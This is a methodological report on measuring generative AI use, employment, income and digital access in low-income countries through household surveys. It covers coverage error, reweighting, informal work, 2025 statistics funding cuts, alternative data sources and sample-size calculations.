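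None of the seven national surveys in the ITU's 2025 comparison came from Africa, South Asia or Mexico. The comparison draws partly on what the subgroup's members presented from their own countries, so a country missing from it may still have an AI question. The ITU's core household indicators, which many countries use as a template, did not yet include AI. At their meeting in September 2025, the ITU's experts agreed only to assess whether adding it was feasible (ITU (2025)).

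### Whom each kind of survey misses

Coverage error arises when some people have no chance of being in the data. For instance, a phone survey can't reach people without phones. In the example country, 80% of men and 60% of women own phones.

| | Men | Women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use among phone owners | 20% | 16% | 4 |
| AI use among people without phones | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| AI use among everyone | 16.4% | 10.4% | 6 |

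The last row comes from weighting the two groups by their size. For women, this is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 2 = 10.4. A phone survey would report only the first row, so it would overstate AI use among both men and women and understate the gap between them by a third. The size of the error for each gender is:

coverage error = share of people missed × (rate among people reached − rate among people missed)

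This gives 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 points for men and 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 points for women. The error is larger for women mainly because more of them lack phones.

Coverage can also distort a trend. Suppose women's phone ownership rises from 60% to 70% and 8% of the new owners use AI, while nobody else's phone ownership or AI use changes. AI use among all women rises from 10.4% to 11%. But the phone survey shows a fall from 16% to about 15%, because the new owners are less likely to use AI than the women who already had phones. An analyst relying on that survey could wrongly report that AI use among women had fallen.

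A late 2024 Afrobarometer survey had even narrower coverage. It phoned 1,200 adults in each of seven African countries and included only mobile phone owners who said they went online. That sample is sensible for the survey's topic, digital use and cybersecurity, but as a source on the gender gap in AI use it would have the same problem as the example, and probably a worse one.

### When reweighting helps

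Statisticians often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to under-represented groups. Suppose 40% of a country's adults live in towns, but 70% of a phone survey's respondents do. If 22% of the urban respondents and 8% of the rural ones use AI, the unweighted estimate of AI use is 17.8%. Weighting each group by its true share of the population gives 0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 8 = 13.6%.

This is correct if rural people without phones use AI as often as rural people with phones. If half of rural adults have no phone and only 2% of those without one use AI, the true rural rate is 5%. Assuming everyone in towns has a phone, the true national rate is 11.8%. Reweighting then removes 4.2 of the 6 points of error. The other 1.8 points remain because reweighting still uses rural phone owners' answers to represent people without phones. In the earlier example, reweighting by gender would not change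 the gap, because the missing people differ from those of the same gender who answered.

An office can still improve on the phone survey if it knows how many men and women own phones, for example from a census. It can then make a plausible assumption about AI use among people without phones. If between 0% and 5% of them use AI, and the rate is the same for men and women, the true gap in the example is between 5.4 and 6.4 points. A small face-to-face survey of people without phones would replace the assumption with data.

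Brazil's two surveys suggest how much error can remain after reweighting. Cetic.br contacted about 16,000 members of the online panel and weighted the 5,250 responses to match its 2024 face-to-face survey. As part of the weighting, it used each respondent's characteristics to estimate their probability of being an internet user. The distribution of these probabilities resembled that of internet users in general, so the panel appeared representative.

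Yet 58% of online panel members in Brazil's lowest economic classes, D and E, had used generative AI, compared with 16% of internet users in those classes who answered face to face. Among people aged 60 and over, the figures were 40% and 6%. Growth in AI use may explain some of the difference, because the face-to-face interviews began in March and the panel answered in August and September. Only the face-to-face survey included children aged 10 to 15, but that can't explain the gap, because 40% of them used AI and leaving them out would lower the face-to-face figure. The most likely explanation for the bulk of the gap is that poor or elderly people who join online panels are unusually keen on digital tools. The direction of the gender gap also differed between the surveys, with women ahead of men in the panel.

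### Cost and speed

The table gives a rough comparison of the three methods.

| | Face-to-face | Phone | Online panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per interview | Highest, because of travel and return visits | Lower | Usually lowest |
| Example | 27,177 homes in Brazil in about six months | 1,200 adults in each of seven African countries in about two months | 5,250 Brazilians in seven weeks |
| Who is missed | People in places interviewers can't enter | People without phones | People who are offline, and those who don't join panels |

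Face-to-face surveys also miss some households. Cetic.br used 319 interviewers but obtained interviews in only 66% of the homes it planned to visit. Violence kept them away from 716 homes, and doormen or others refused them access to 1,733. The response rate was 85% in the state of Sergipe and 46% in Rio de Janeiro. If residents of guarded apartment blocks are richer than average, the survey probably understates AI use a little.

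Interviewers can also invent answers, though this is harder when they call from an office where a supervisor can listen. Cetic.br checked a third of its interviews through return visits, recordings and phone calls. At the ITU meeting, a researcher from Johns Hopkins University presented software that flagged implausible or fabricated responses during a household survey in the Indian state of Bihar.

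For a baseline, face-to-face interviews are worth the extra cost wherever many people lack phones. A statistical office could run them once a year and phone some of the same people in between. The office would already know from the interviews who had no phone and whether they used AI, so it could estimate how leaving them out affected the phone results.

### South Africa in surveys and telemetry

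Survey results and company estimates can differ widely for the same country. *AI use in SA surges across learning, work, life decisions* (Malinga, 2026) reports that 70% of South African adults had used an AI chatbot, based on an online survey of 1,000 people that Ipsos conducted for Google in September and October 2025. Microsoft's AI User Share for South Africa was 21.1% in the second half of that year, as quoted in Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent*.

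Much of the difference probably comes from the sample. Ipsos reached people online, so its 70% can't describe adults who are offline. If three quarters of adults were online and nobody else used chatbots, the national figure would be about 53%. If the South African survey also overstated use by the same ratio as the Brazilian panel, which gave 58% where interviewers found 32%, the figure would be about 29%. That estimate is rough because it relies on a ratio from another country, but it is much closer to Microsoft's.

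The remaining difference could come from what each source counts. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 counts as having used one, but wouldn't appear in Microsoft's monthly logs. Microsoft's figure could also be too low because its logs miss people who use AI only inside WhatsApp, and the Brazilian panel suggests Meta's WhatsApp assistant is about as popular as ChatGPT.

The South African awareness survey supports the lower end of the range. If 37% of people had never heard of AI, at most 63% could knowingly have used it, and many of those who knew very little about it probably hadn't. Interviewers spoke to people in rural and urban areas, in each person's preferred official language. Asking whether people had used a chatbot in the last three months could have narrowed the range much further.

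### A short set of questions

A country that can't afford a new survey could add these questions to an existing one:

1. In the last three months, have you used a tool like ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI in WhatsApp to find information or to make text, pictures or computer code? (Yes; no; never heard of such tools)
2. How often did you use them? (Daily or almost daily; at least once a week; less often)
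3. Did you use them for your job or business, for study, or for private purposes? (Several answers allowed)
4. Do you have your own mobile phone? (Only if the survey doesn't already ask)

These questions fit best in the labour force survey because it already records occupation, hours and informal work. Where that survey runs too rarely, a survey of living standards could include them instead, as Viet Nam's does with questions on digital technology. The three-month reference period allows comparison with Brazil and the EU. The answer "never heard of such tools" measures awareness without a separate question, and analysts can use the fourth question to correct later phone surveys.

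Interviewers should ask everyone the first question about AI use, including people who say they don't use the internet. Cetic.br counted 157 million Brazilians who said they used the internet, but 163 million when it included people who did things on their phones that require a connection. A questionnaire that didn't ask the other 6 million about AI would record them all as non-users, even if they sent voice messages to an assistant every day.

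The questions also need testing in each language before fieldwork starts. The ITU's experts recommend asking a few people what they think a question means. For example, in Cetic.br's test interviews about internet connections, some people called theirs a "modem", so Cetic.br removed the word from the option for mobile networks to avoid confusion. Before settling the wording, an office should also consult the subgroup's later report, ITU's *EGH subgroup on measuring the use of AI through household surveys* (2026). After the first round, it should keep the core of the question unchanged. If it has to revise the wording, it can give the old version to a random half of the respondents for one round.

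## Measuring employment, income and access in low-income countries

Questions about AI use fit best in a labour force survey, but many poorer countries run one only occasionally. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, *Eroding Participation in Labor Force Surveys*, Fotopoulou, Kejji and colleagues (2026) checked how often 70 low-income countries released labour data between 2022 and 2024. Ten released figures monthly or quarterly, and 62% had none. A baseline for generative AI would have to come from those years.

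The IMF's low-income group includes many more countries than the World Bank's, which has about 25. The study also used a commercial database, which may lack figures that a statistical office posted only on its own website. Some of the missing countries may therefore have a usable survey that foreign analysts overlook.

### What a statistical office has to work with

In sub-Saharan Africa, only 11% of countries publish labour data within 90 days, compared with 93% in Europe, according to Fotopoulou and colleagues. Many low-income countries take more than two years. Often the statistics office runs no separate labour force survey and instead adds a few questions about work to a broader household survey when it has the money for one.

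Long gaps between surveys make it hard to date a change. Suppose the example country ran surveys in 2019 and 2026, and the share of young women in the capital with clerical jobs fell from 5.6% to 4.2%. If the share fell by the same amount every year, it was 5.0% in 2022 and fell another 0.8 points by 2026. But the two surveys would show the same figures if the whole fall had happened during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed.

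International data collections can hide differences in when and how countries' figures were produced. The World Bank has household survey data for 100 economies from 2020 to 2026, which it uses to measure poverty and access to basic services. A 2020 survey is a baseline for generative AI, but a 2025 survey is a follow-up, so an analyst who compared two countries in the collection might be comparing one before the change with another after it. For unemployment, Our World in Data has a chart showing which countries have national figures and which have only the ILO's modelled estimates. A few countries, such as Sudan, lack even a published modelled estimate for some recent years.

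Surveys also differ in how finely they code occupations. The ILO's classification has four levels, each adding a digit. Data entry clerks (4132) are part of keyboard operators (413), who are part of general and keyboard clerks (41), who are part of clerical support workers (4). With only the first digit, an analyst can't separate data entry clerks from stock clerks and mail carriers, whose work is much more physical. For nine of the 50 countries where Gmyrek and colleagues had four-digit codes, the data came from a harmonised West African survey of living standards, so a country can have detailed occupation data without a regular labour force survey. Statistical offices should also keep the job descriptions that interviewers write down, because staff can recode them later.

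Censuses are overdue in many of the same places. UNFPA (2026), the UN's population agency, reports that 35 countries held no census in the round from 2015 to 2024. The share of the world's population covered fell from 93% in the previous round to 85%. Intelpoint's *Twelve African countries have gone at least a decade* (2026) notes that donors had committed $200 million to the Democratic Republic of the Congo's second-ever census, but fieldwork had not started by July 2026.

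An old census also makes surveys less accurate, because statistical offices use it to choose which neighbourhoods to visit. Suppose 6% of young women in the capital's older districts are clerks, compared with 2% in settlements built since the last census. If those settlements grow from 10% to 30% of the city, the citywide share of young women who are clerks falls from 5.6% to 4.8%. A survey that visits only the older districts would produce an estimate of 6% both times.

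### Why unemployment stays low

Three quarters of the world's countries had unemployment rates below 10% in 2025, according to Our World in Data (2026). One of them was Colombia, where almost 57% of workers have informal jobs. Unemployment figures count only people who have no work at all, are looking for it and could start soon. Someone without savings or unemployment benefit can rarely afford to spend months looking, so most people who lose a job take the first work they can find. Women in low-income countries also work in large numbers out of necessity, often in subsistence farming or informal jobs, according to the World Bank's *FAQ* on jobs.

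Many of the losses from AI would therefore end up in informal work. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* reports that 57.8% of workers worldwide were in informal employment in 2024, as were nearly nine in ten workers in sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries.

Suppose an insurance company in the example country dismisses 100 young clerks, who each worked 40 hours a week for 100 a month. Six months later, 10 are looking for work and 70 sell food or phone credit for 20 hours a week, earning 40 a month. The other 20 help in a relative's shop for 15 hours a week without pay, but still count as employed because the shop sells to customers.

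| | Before | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Total hours per week | 4,000 | 1,700 | −57.5% |
| Total earnings per month | 10,000 | 2,800 | −72% |
| In informal employment | 0 | 90 | +90 people |

Nine in ten of these women would appear unharmed if employment were the only measure. Earnings show the harm best, but hours worked are easier to collect, and nearly every labour force survey already includes them.

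The ILO's measure of underemployment would capture part of the loss. It counts people who work few hours, want more and are available to work them. Many of the street sellers would qualify. The measure would exclude a mother who says she couldn't work longer because she has nobody to look after her children, and a clerk who kept her 40 hours but took a pay cut.

People can also become informal workers without changing jobs, for instance if an employer replaces a contract with work by the day. To detect this, interviewers can ask employees whether they get paid leave and whether their employer pays into a pension or health scheme. Interviewers usually ask self-employed people whether their business is registered. If a statistical office changes these criteria between survey rounds, it will reclassify some people even though their work hasn't changed.

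Some evidence suggests that technology affects informal workers more than formal ones. Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, cite a study of Chile in which automation affected informal employees three times as much as formal ones after the pandemic. The study covered automation in general, and the ratio may well differ for generative AI, which is better suited to the office tasks common in formal jobs. Still, a payroll register in Chile would have shown only the smaller effect, the one on formal employees.

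### Jobs that depend on clients abroad

Gmyrek and colleagues cite a fall in service jobs outsourced to developing countries, as well as research in which online demand for writers and translators collapsed after ChatGPT's launch. Another study they cite found that job postings for tasks such as writing and coding fell by 21% relative to postings for manual-intensive work. These studies measure client demand, so they don't show where the freelancers who lost work live or what they did next.

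A labour force survey can follow the workers, but it usually records a translator with clients in Paris and one who works for the local courts simply as self-employed. It would distinguish them if it also asked whether their main customers are in the country or abroad, and whether they find work through a website or app. Call-centre staff have a local employer, so interviewers should ask them whose customers they serve.

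If 0.5% of workers serve foreign clients, 10,000 interviews would reach only about 50 of them, so the office would again have to pool rounds or interview extra households. Recruiting freelancers through a platform would be cheaper, but it would miss anyone who had already given up and left, the group that matters most here.

### Wages, profits and consumption

Wages are the easiest kind of income to measure and to split by gender, since employees are paid individually. But wage data cover only employees, who are a minority of workers in many low-income countries. Many countries also lack published breakdowns. Fotopoulou and colleagues found that 44% of sub-Saharan African countries had earnings data broken down by at least one of sex, age, education and industry, while 67% had such data for employment.

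Profits are much harder to measure. Few street sellers keep accounts, trade changes with the seasons, and sellers often take stock home to feed their families. Small errors in sales also become large errors in profit. Suppose a food seller takes in 300 in a month and spends 240 on ingredients, fuel and transport, which leaves 60. If she remembers her costs correctly but overstates her sales by 10%, at 330, her recorded profit is 90, which is 50% too high.

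Asking directly how much was left after expenses avoids subtracting one uncertain number from another. A short recall period also helps, provided the office spreads its interviews over the year. If it asks about last week's profit in December 2022 and again in June 2026, the difference will mostly reflect Christmas trade.

Splitting profits by gender requires a rule for family businesses. Suppose a couple's stall makes a profit of 100 a month, and the wife works 30 of the stall's 50 weekly hours. Her income is 0 if the statistical office credits all the profit to her husband as the owner, 50 if it divides the profit equally and 60 if it divides it by hours worked. None of these rules is obviously right. Recording the hours and who controls the money lets analysts try more than one. A baseline is usable only if the follow-up applies the same rule.

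The ILO uses models to fill gaps in the data. To estimate women's share of labour income, it first imputes an income to every worker in a survey sample (ILO 2024), and its model then produces a complete set of estimates across countries and years. These estimates are reasonable for world totals but a poor baseline for self-employed women, because their actual earnings could fall without changing the characteristics used in the imputation.

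Household consumption is the usual measure of living standards in poor countries, but the surveys are rare. In 2015 the World Bank committed to helping the 78 poorest countries run a broad household survey every three years. *Poverty monitoring in crisis* (Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, 2026) puts the actual interval for consumption surveys in low-income countries at seven years. For the years in between, the World Bank projects incomes from the latest survey, generally assuming that they grow in line with the national economy (Our World in Data, 2026). A projection that raises everyone's income by the same percentage can't show whether a particular group, such as clerks, fell behind.

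A short survey, with 10 to 20 questions about things that go with consumption, such as housing or possessions, is a cheaper way to update the figures. Statisticians train a model on the last full survey and use it to predict consumption from the short one. Yoshida and colleagues say this can provide nearly real-time poverty estimates at a fraction of the cost. It works as long as the relationship between the answers and consumption holds. For example, a model might predict that households with an office worker consume 40% more than others. If AI lowers office workers' pay but they keep their jobs, the model will still predict the old level of consumption. Including a question about pay in the short survey would reduce that risk.

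Even a full consumption survey can't separate women's consumption from men's within a household. Researchers can use it to compare households headed by women with other households, but most working women don't head a household.

### From electricity to skill

To use a chatbot, a person needs electricity, a device, an internet connection, data they can afford, a language the tool handles well, and some skill. Surveys can measure each of these, though the usual questions have weaknesses.

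The World Bank estimates that 41% of workers in low-income countries have no electricity at home. They may still charge a phone at a kiosk or at work, while a household with a connection may have power for only a few hours a day. Asking how often in the past week someone couldn't charge their phone would be more useful than asking whether their home has electricity. For devices, the important distinctions are between a smartphone and a basic phone, and between owning a phone and borrowing one.

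The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026) reports that about 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline. The region has 18% of the world's population, or roughly 1.5 billion people, so about 60% of its people are offline, counting young children.

Internet access is usually worse in rural areas. Mahler and colleagues note that many rural and low-income people rely on mobile devices because there are no fibre networks. A national figure can hide a large gap between urban and rural areas. For example, the average share of adults online in low-income countries is 32%. If a country at that average has 60% of its adults in rural areas, and 60% of its urban adults are online, then only about 13% of its rural adults are.

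Many people who have mobile coverage can't afford much data. In poorer countries, 5 gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of the average person's budget, according to Mahler and colleagues. Food takes about 60% of the household budget, so the package would use more than a third of what remains. Someone with half the average budget would have to spend more than 30% of it on the same package. But typed conversations with a chatbot use very little data, so the 5-gigabyte benchmark probably overstates the cost of basic AI use. Interviewers could ask what people spend on data and whether they ran out last month.

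Language and skill are the least measured aspects of access. English accounts for nearly half of web addresses, and models are often less accurate in languages spoken mainly in poorer countries. A survey can record which languages each person speaks and reads, and analysts can then compare the answers with tests of how well AI tools work in those languages.

Mahler and colleagues cite an ITU estimate that under 5% of people in low-income countries had basic digital skills in 2023, meaning that they used things like email, web search and online transactions. Far more people are online, and many of them presumably use their phones for little besides messaging. They would count as unskilled under this indicator, yet someone who can send a voice message can talk to an assistant in a messaging app. A statistical office that used the indicator to estimate who can use AI would leave out many people.

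Measuring access by household hides differences between men and women. The Latin American and West African surveys in the ILO and World Bank study record internet access once per household, while the OECD's survey of mostly richer countries records it for individuals. Suppose 40 of 100 married couples have a smartphone. In 30 of those homes only the husband uses it, and in 10 both spouses do. A household question would show 40% access for both men and women, while asking each person would show 40% for men and 10% for women.

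Measuring access and income in the same survey also matters. According to a World Bank blog, data on income, infrastructure and education often come from separate surveys, so nobody can tell how the problems overlap. If 50% of women are poor in one survey and 70% are offline in another, the share who are both could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. Most poor women would be online and could learn to use AI if the overlap were 20%, but none would be online if it were 50%.

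### The funding cuts of 2025

Donors pay for much of this work. Worldwide support for data and statistics reached a record $1.145 billion in 2023, according to *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys. But in February 2025 the US government ended its support for the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which it had funded for 40 years, and more than two dozen active surveys stopped. The cancelled contract was worth $236.8 million and was due to run until 2029, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*.

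The DHS has covered over 90 countries, roughly every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. It focuses mainly on the health of mothers and children, but recent questionnaires also ask women and men separately whether they own a mobile phone and use the internet. In some countries, their answers are the best available baseline for the gender gap in access.

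The DHS Program has survived in a reduced form. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and six new datasets had come out in the previous six months. The Gates Foundation had given $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and the foundation has had limited success in attracting other donors. A UN task force plans to propose long-term solutions in March 2027. The DHS Program has promised to keep existing data free online, so old baselines should remain available. But donors have not yet paid for updating the questionnaires, so a question about AI is unlikely in the near future.

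The cuts affected far more than one programme. The Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys asked statistical offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries about their funding between May and September 2025, and 68 replied. Of these, 45 had lost funding since January, including all 11 from low-income countries. The losses affected 181 surveys, including labour force surveys and surveys of living conditions. About one in six of the 181 was cancelled and three in ten were delayed.

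Only about a third of the affected surveys in low- and lower-middle-income countries were still going ahead, compared with more than three quarters in upper-middle-income countries. The cuts came from national governments as well as foreign donors; 71% of the offices that lost money reported reductions from their own governments.

These figures probably exaggerate how common the cuts were, because offices that had lost money had more reason to reply. But even if none of the 14 low-income countries that didn't reply had lost funding, 11 of 25 would have, which is still a large share. The cuts severely affected innovation and modernisation more often than any other part of the offices' work, so the offices may be less likely to add new questions about AI.

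Delaying a survey can leave a statistical office unable to tell when a change happened. Suppose an office planned surveys for 2025 and 2027 but runs only the second. It can still measure how much had changed by 2027, but it can't tell whether clerks became worse off before or after employers in the capital started buying AI tools.

### Phone records, satellite images and job advertisements

Just over half of the offices that lost funding have turned to administrative records and other non-traditional data, or plan to. These sources are quick and can cover small areas, but statisticians need surveys to check them against, so they become less reliable as the surveys disappear.

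Mobile operators record when and roughly where each subscriber makes calls, and how much credit they buy. Analysts can survey a few thousand subscribers about their living standards, train a model to predict those standards from phone records, and apply it to everyone else on the network. This can produce monthly estimates for individual districts. The estimates leave out people without phones and can't reliably distinguish between people who share one. If a woman uses a SIM card registered to her husband, the operator's records show a man. People also move their calls to internet apps, which the operator can't see in the same detail, so a fall in ordinary calls could look like a fall in income.

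A model can estimate a neighbourhood's wealth from the roofs, roads, fields and night lights in satellite images. The images cover places that interviewers can't reach, and archives go back many years, so an analyst can still obtain images from 2022, an advantage over nearly every other source. But they don't show residents' age, gender or occupation, and buildings change slowly, so they wouldn't reveal that the 100 clerks had been dismissed. For tracking AI's effects, the images are most useful for finding settlements that have grown up since the last census, so that a survey can include them.

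Online job advertisements are more relevant because they list an occupation and a city. Fotopoulou and colleagues value hiring-platform data for their detail and speed, but conclude that the data can't replace official employment figures and cover countries and occupations unevenly. Online advertisements also leave out most informal hiring.

Online job advertisements can also increase while vacancies fall, if employers advertise a larger share of vacancies online. Suppose employers in the capital had 1,000 clerical vacancies in 2022 and advertised 20% of them online, producing 200 advertisements. If they have 700 vacancies in 2026 and advertise 40% online, there are 280 advertisements, a 40% increase despite a 30% fall in vacancies. A small annual survey of how employers filled their last few clerical posts would give the share advertised online, which statisticians could use to correct the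 count.

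## How many people each breakdown needs

Even a labour force survey with the right questions can include too few young female clerks to show whether their number has fallen. A statistical office can check this before fieldwork by calculating the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that a survey of a given size is likely to detect.

### Deriving the minimum detectable effect

Suppose a share p of a group has clerical jobs and interviewers reach n members of the group at random. Chance makes the estimated share differ from p, typically by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is its standard error. Real surveys don't select people independently, and this raises the variance (the square of the standard error) by a factor D, the design effect. The change between two independent rounds contains the errors of both, so the variances add up:

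standard error of the change = √(2p(1 − p)D/n)

An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm treats a change as real only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, about half of all surveys would produce an estimate below the line. For 80% of surveys to clear it, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That 80% is the survey's power, which J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, defines as the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. Adding 1.96 and 0.84 gives 2.8:

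minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)D/n)

The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* uses the same 2.8 for comparing a treated group with a control group.

### The young clerks in the capital

Suppose the example country surveys 20,000 adults per round, of whom 1,200 are women under 30 in the capital region, and 5% of those women have clerical jobs. With a design effect of 1.5, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.5 ÷ 1,200), or about 3 percentage points. This slightly overstates the minimum for large falls, because a smaller share also has a smaller standard error. Allowing for that gives 2.6 points. The clerical share could therefore fall from 5% to 2.4%, a loss of more than half of the jobs, and the office would still have a one in five chance of missing it.

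The result is so poor because the sample contains only about 60 clerks. Detecting a one-point fall requires about 11,200 young women per round. To reach that many with a sample proportional to the population, the office would have to interview nearly 190,000 adults.

A sample large enough to detect a one-point fall would still be too small for the example claim, whose threshold is a 10% shortfall, or half a point. Detecting a change half as large requires four times the sample, or about 44,700 young women in a region that has only 400,000. With a sample of 1,200, the survey would detect a half-point fall about 7% of the time. Comparing the result with shop work raises the uncertainty by about a quarter in this example, because the shop share has its own sampling error.

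American researchers face the same problem with a much larger survey. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey to compare workers aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49, in exposed and other occupations. For November 2022 to June 2025, it estimates a relative decline of about 2% for the young exposed workers, but the minimum detectable effect was about 11%, so a decline of 8% could easily have gone undetected. For July 2025 to September 2026, the estimated decline is about 12%, but it shrinks to 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when every combination of occupation and state counts equally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues turned to payroll records partly because of this problem. Their main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, though it contains few firms with fewer than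 10 employees.

### Why neighbours count for less

The design effect comes mostly from saving on travel. Interviewers visit a limited number of neighbourhoods and interview several households in each, and neighbours tend to resemble one another. If the first five women on a street work in the same market, a sixth interview there adds less information than one across town. A common approximation is:

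D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people interviewed per neighbourhood and ρ measures how similar neighbours are. *Labour Force Survey Methodology* (2024), from Rwanda's statistics office (NISR), puts ρ at about 0.011 for unemployment. At that value, 50 interviews per neighbourhood would give a design effect of about 1.5, and 25 would give about 1.3. NISR cut the number of households per neighbourhood from 25 to 12 when it redesigned the survey. With fewer households in each neighbourhood, interviewers have to travel to more places for the same number of interviews.

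The design effect also depends on the indicator and the group. NISR's *Labour Force Survey 2025* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.59 for women's unemployment rate and 2.27 for their employment-to-population ratio. It is 3.17 for the employment ratio of men and women together, partly because each neighbourhood then contributes more people. If clerical work in the example country had a design effect of 2.27 instead of 1.5, the minimum detectable effect would rise from about 3 points to 3.8. An office can calculate the right value from its own earlier survey rounds.

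### Published figures that rested on too few people

Rwanda's statistics office, NISR, used its old survey to publish yearly figures for each of the country's 30 districts, though the sample hardly supported them. When NISR reviewed the 2022 data, it found that sampling errors in most districts were too large even to derive reliable design effects for planning the next survey. A reader who compared two districts, or the same district in two different years, could easily have mistaken chance variation for a real difference.

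NISR responded with a sample of 26,496 household interviews a year. In the smaller districts, it aims for a standard error of at most 15% of the estimate when 6% of people aged 16 and over are unemployed. That is 0.9 percentage points, so by the 2.8 rule the smallest detectable change between two independent years is about 3.6 points. Unemployment in such a district could rise by half, from 6% to 9%, without the survey reliably detecting it. Within a single age group or gender, the smallest detectable change would be larger still.

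A figure from a small sample can still show correctly whether something is rising or falling. In 2025, American media reported that 300,000 Black women had recently lost their jobs or left the labour force. EPI's *What's behind rising unemployment for Black workers?* (2025) cautioned that such counts are based on a small part of the monthly sample, and doubted the number. Employment rates over several months were better evidence. The same paper showed that Black women's employment rate had fallen from 59.2% in January to 57.3% in August, and that the decline had begun in early 2024. According to IWPR's *One Year into Trump's Second Term, Black Women Face Disproportionate Job Losses* (2026), revised data put the loss between January and August at 251,000.

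Samples can also shrink after they are designed. Falling response rates led the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) to suspend its labour force estimates in October 2023. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* (2023) notes that ONS could provide only national headline figures that month, and that removing a pandemic-era boost to the sample in July had made the problem worse. Uhlig's *Labour force survey 'collapsed to only five individuals' ONS internal emails reveal* reports that an ONS official wrote in an internal email that the sample for one industry had fallen to five people. ONS also cancelled its November 2023 release on young people outside work and education. Its *Young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), UK* (August 2026) still warned of volatility in such detailed breakdowns.

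### Larger and repeated samples

The table shows what several remedies would achieve for the young women in the example, all with a design effect of 1.5.

| Design | Young women interviewed in the capital | Smallest detectable change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original survey | 1,200 per round | 3.1 points | |
| Twice as many interviews in the capital, same national total | 2,400 per round | 2.2 points | Less precise national figures |
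| Four independent quarters pooled | 4,800 per year | 1.5 points | Blurred timing |
| Same women interviewed in both rounds | 1,200 per round | 1.4 points | Misses new entrants; people drop out |
| Extra interviews with young women only | 11,200 per round | 1.0 point | 10,000 more interviews per round |

Oversampling means interviewing more of a group than its share of the population. Suppose the capital has 30% of the country's adults, so 6,000 of the 20,000 interviews take place there. If the office doubles that to 12,000 and keeps the total fixed, 8,000 interviews remain for the rest of the country. After weighting, the national figures are about as precise as those from a proportional sample of 14,500. NISR made a similar trade-off when it gave Kigali's three districts 1,344 household interviews each per year, compared with 576 in the smallest samples.

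Adding interviews avoids the loss of national precision but costs money. Rwanda's 96 interviewers complete 6,624 household interviews in a month-long round, or 69 each. If half of the homes in the example country's capital had a woman under 30, finding another 10,000 of these women would mean visiting about 20,000 homes. At Rwanda's pace, that would take about 290 interviewers a month. About half the visits would be to homes with no woman under 30, although a recent list of residents would reduce that number.

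Pooling quarters costs nothing extra if the survey already runs all year, but a sudden fall in July would look half as large in that year's average. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco split an American survey of around 100,000 people into six groups by age and AI exposure. They used 12-month moving averages because some groups had few observations. These averages have a similar drawback, since an abrupt change takes a full year to show up completely.

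The gain from pooling also depends on interviewing different people each quarter. In Rwanda, each household answers in two consecutive quarters, skips two, then answers in two more, so a year's 26,496 interviews come from only about 14,900 households. If women's answers three months apart have a correlation of 0.8, interviewing the same woman twice gives about as much information as 1.1 interviews with different women.

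Interviewing the same people again is much more useful for measuring change. A woman who is a clerk in both rounds, or in neither, adds no noise to the estimated change. If all the women are the same in both rounds and the correlation between rounds is 0.8, the standard error of the change falls by more than half. If only half the women are in both rounds, as when NISR compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, the detectable change in the example is 2.4 points.

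These gains would mostly disappear between 2022 and 2026. People change jobs over four years, so the correlation would be lower, and a rotating survey like Rwanda's would have replaced every household by then. An office that kept its 2022 respondents' contact details could try to find them again. But women aged 15 to 29 in 2022 are 19 to 33 four years later, so the group would include nobody who had just left school. The office would also need a fresh sample of young women to detect whether employers had stopped hiring beginners.

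### Coarser groups

Merging groups increases the number of interviews per group without enlarging the survey, but it can make a change harder to detect. Suppose the survey includes 3,000 women of all ages in the capital, 5% of whom are clerks. The smallest detectable change is 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for young women alone. But if the clerical share falls by 3 points among young women and stays the same among older women, it falls by only 1.2 points among all women. The survey would have about a 40% chance of detecting that fall, compared with a nearly 80% chance of detecting the 3-point fall among young women alone.

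In general, making a group k times larger reduces the smallest detectable change by a factor of √k, but if only the original group changes, the average change across the larger group is smaller by a factor of k. Merging groups therefore helps only if the added people go through a similar change. Young women in the country's other large cities may be a better addition to young women in the capital than older women there, if the same banks and telephone companies employ young women in all these cities. The office should decide which groups to merge before looking at the results.

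### Borrowing from other data

Small-area estimation combines a survey with other data to produce figures for groups in which the survey reached few or no people. The standard method is the Fay–Herriot model, published in 1979. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) recounts that Fay and Herriot used it to estimate incomes in American places with fewer than 1,000 people. They predicted these from incomes in the surrounding county, tax returns and census data on housing. The Census Bureau adopted the method.

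The model starts from the survey's own estimate for each area, called the direct estimate, and a prediction based on other data. It then takes a weighted average:

combined estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction

γ = A ÷ (A + V)

V is the sampling variance of the direct estimate. A is the variance of the areas' true values around their predictions. Statisticians estimate A from all areas together. An area with few interviews has a large V, so the prediction gets most of the weight, but with enough interviews V shrinks and most of the weight moves to the area's own data.

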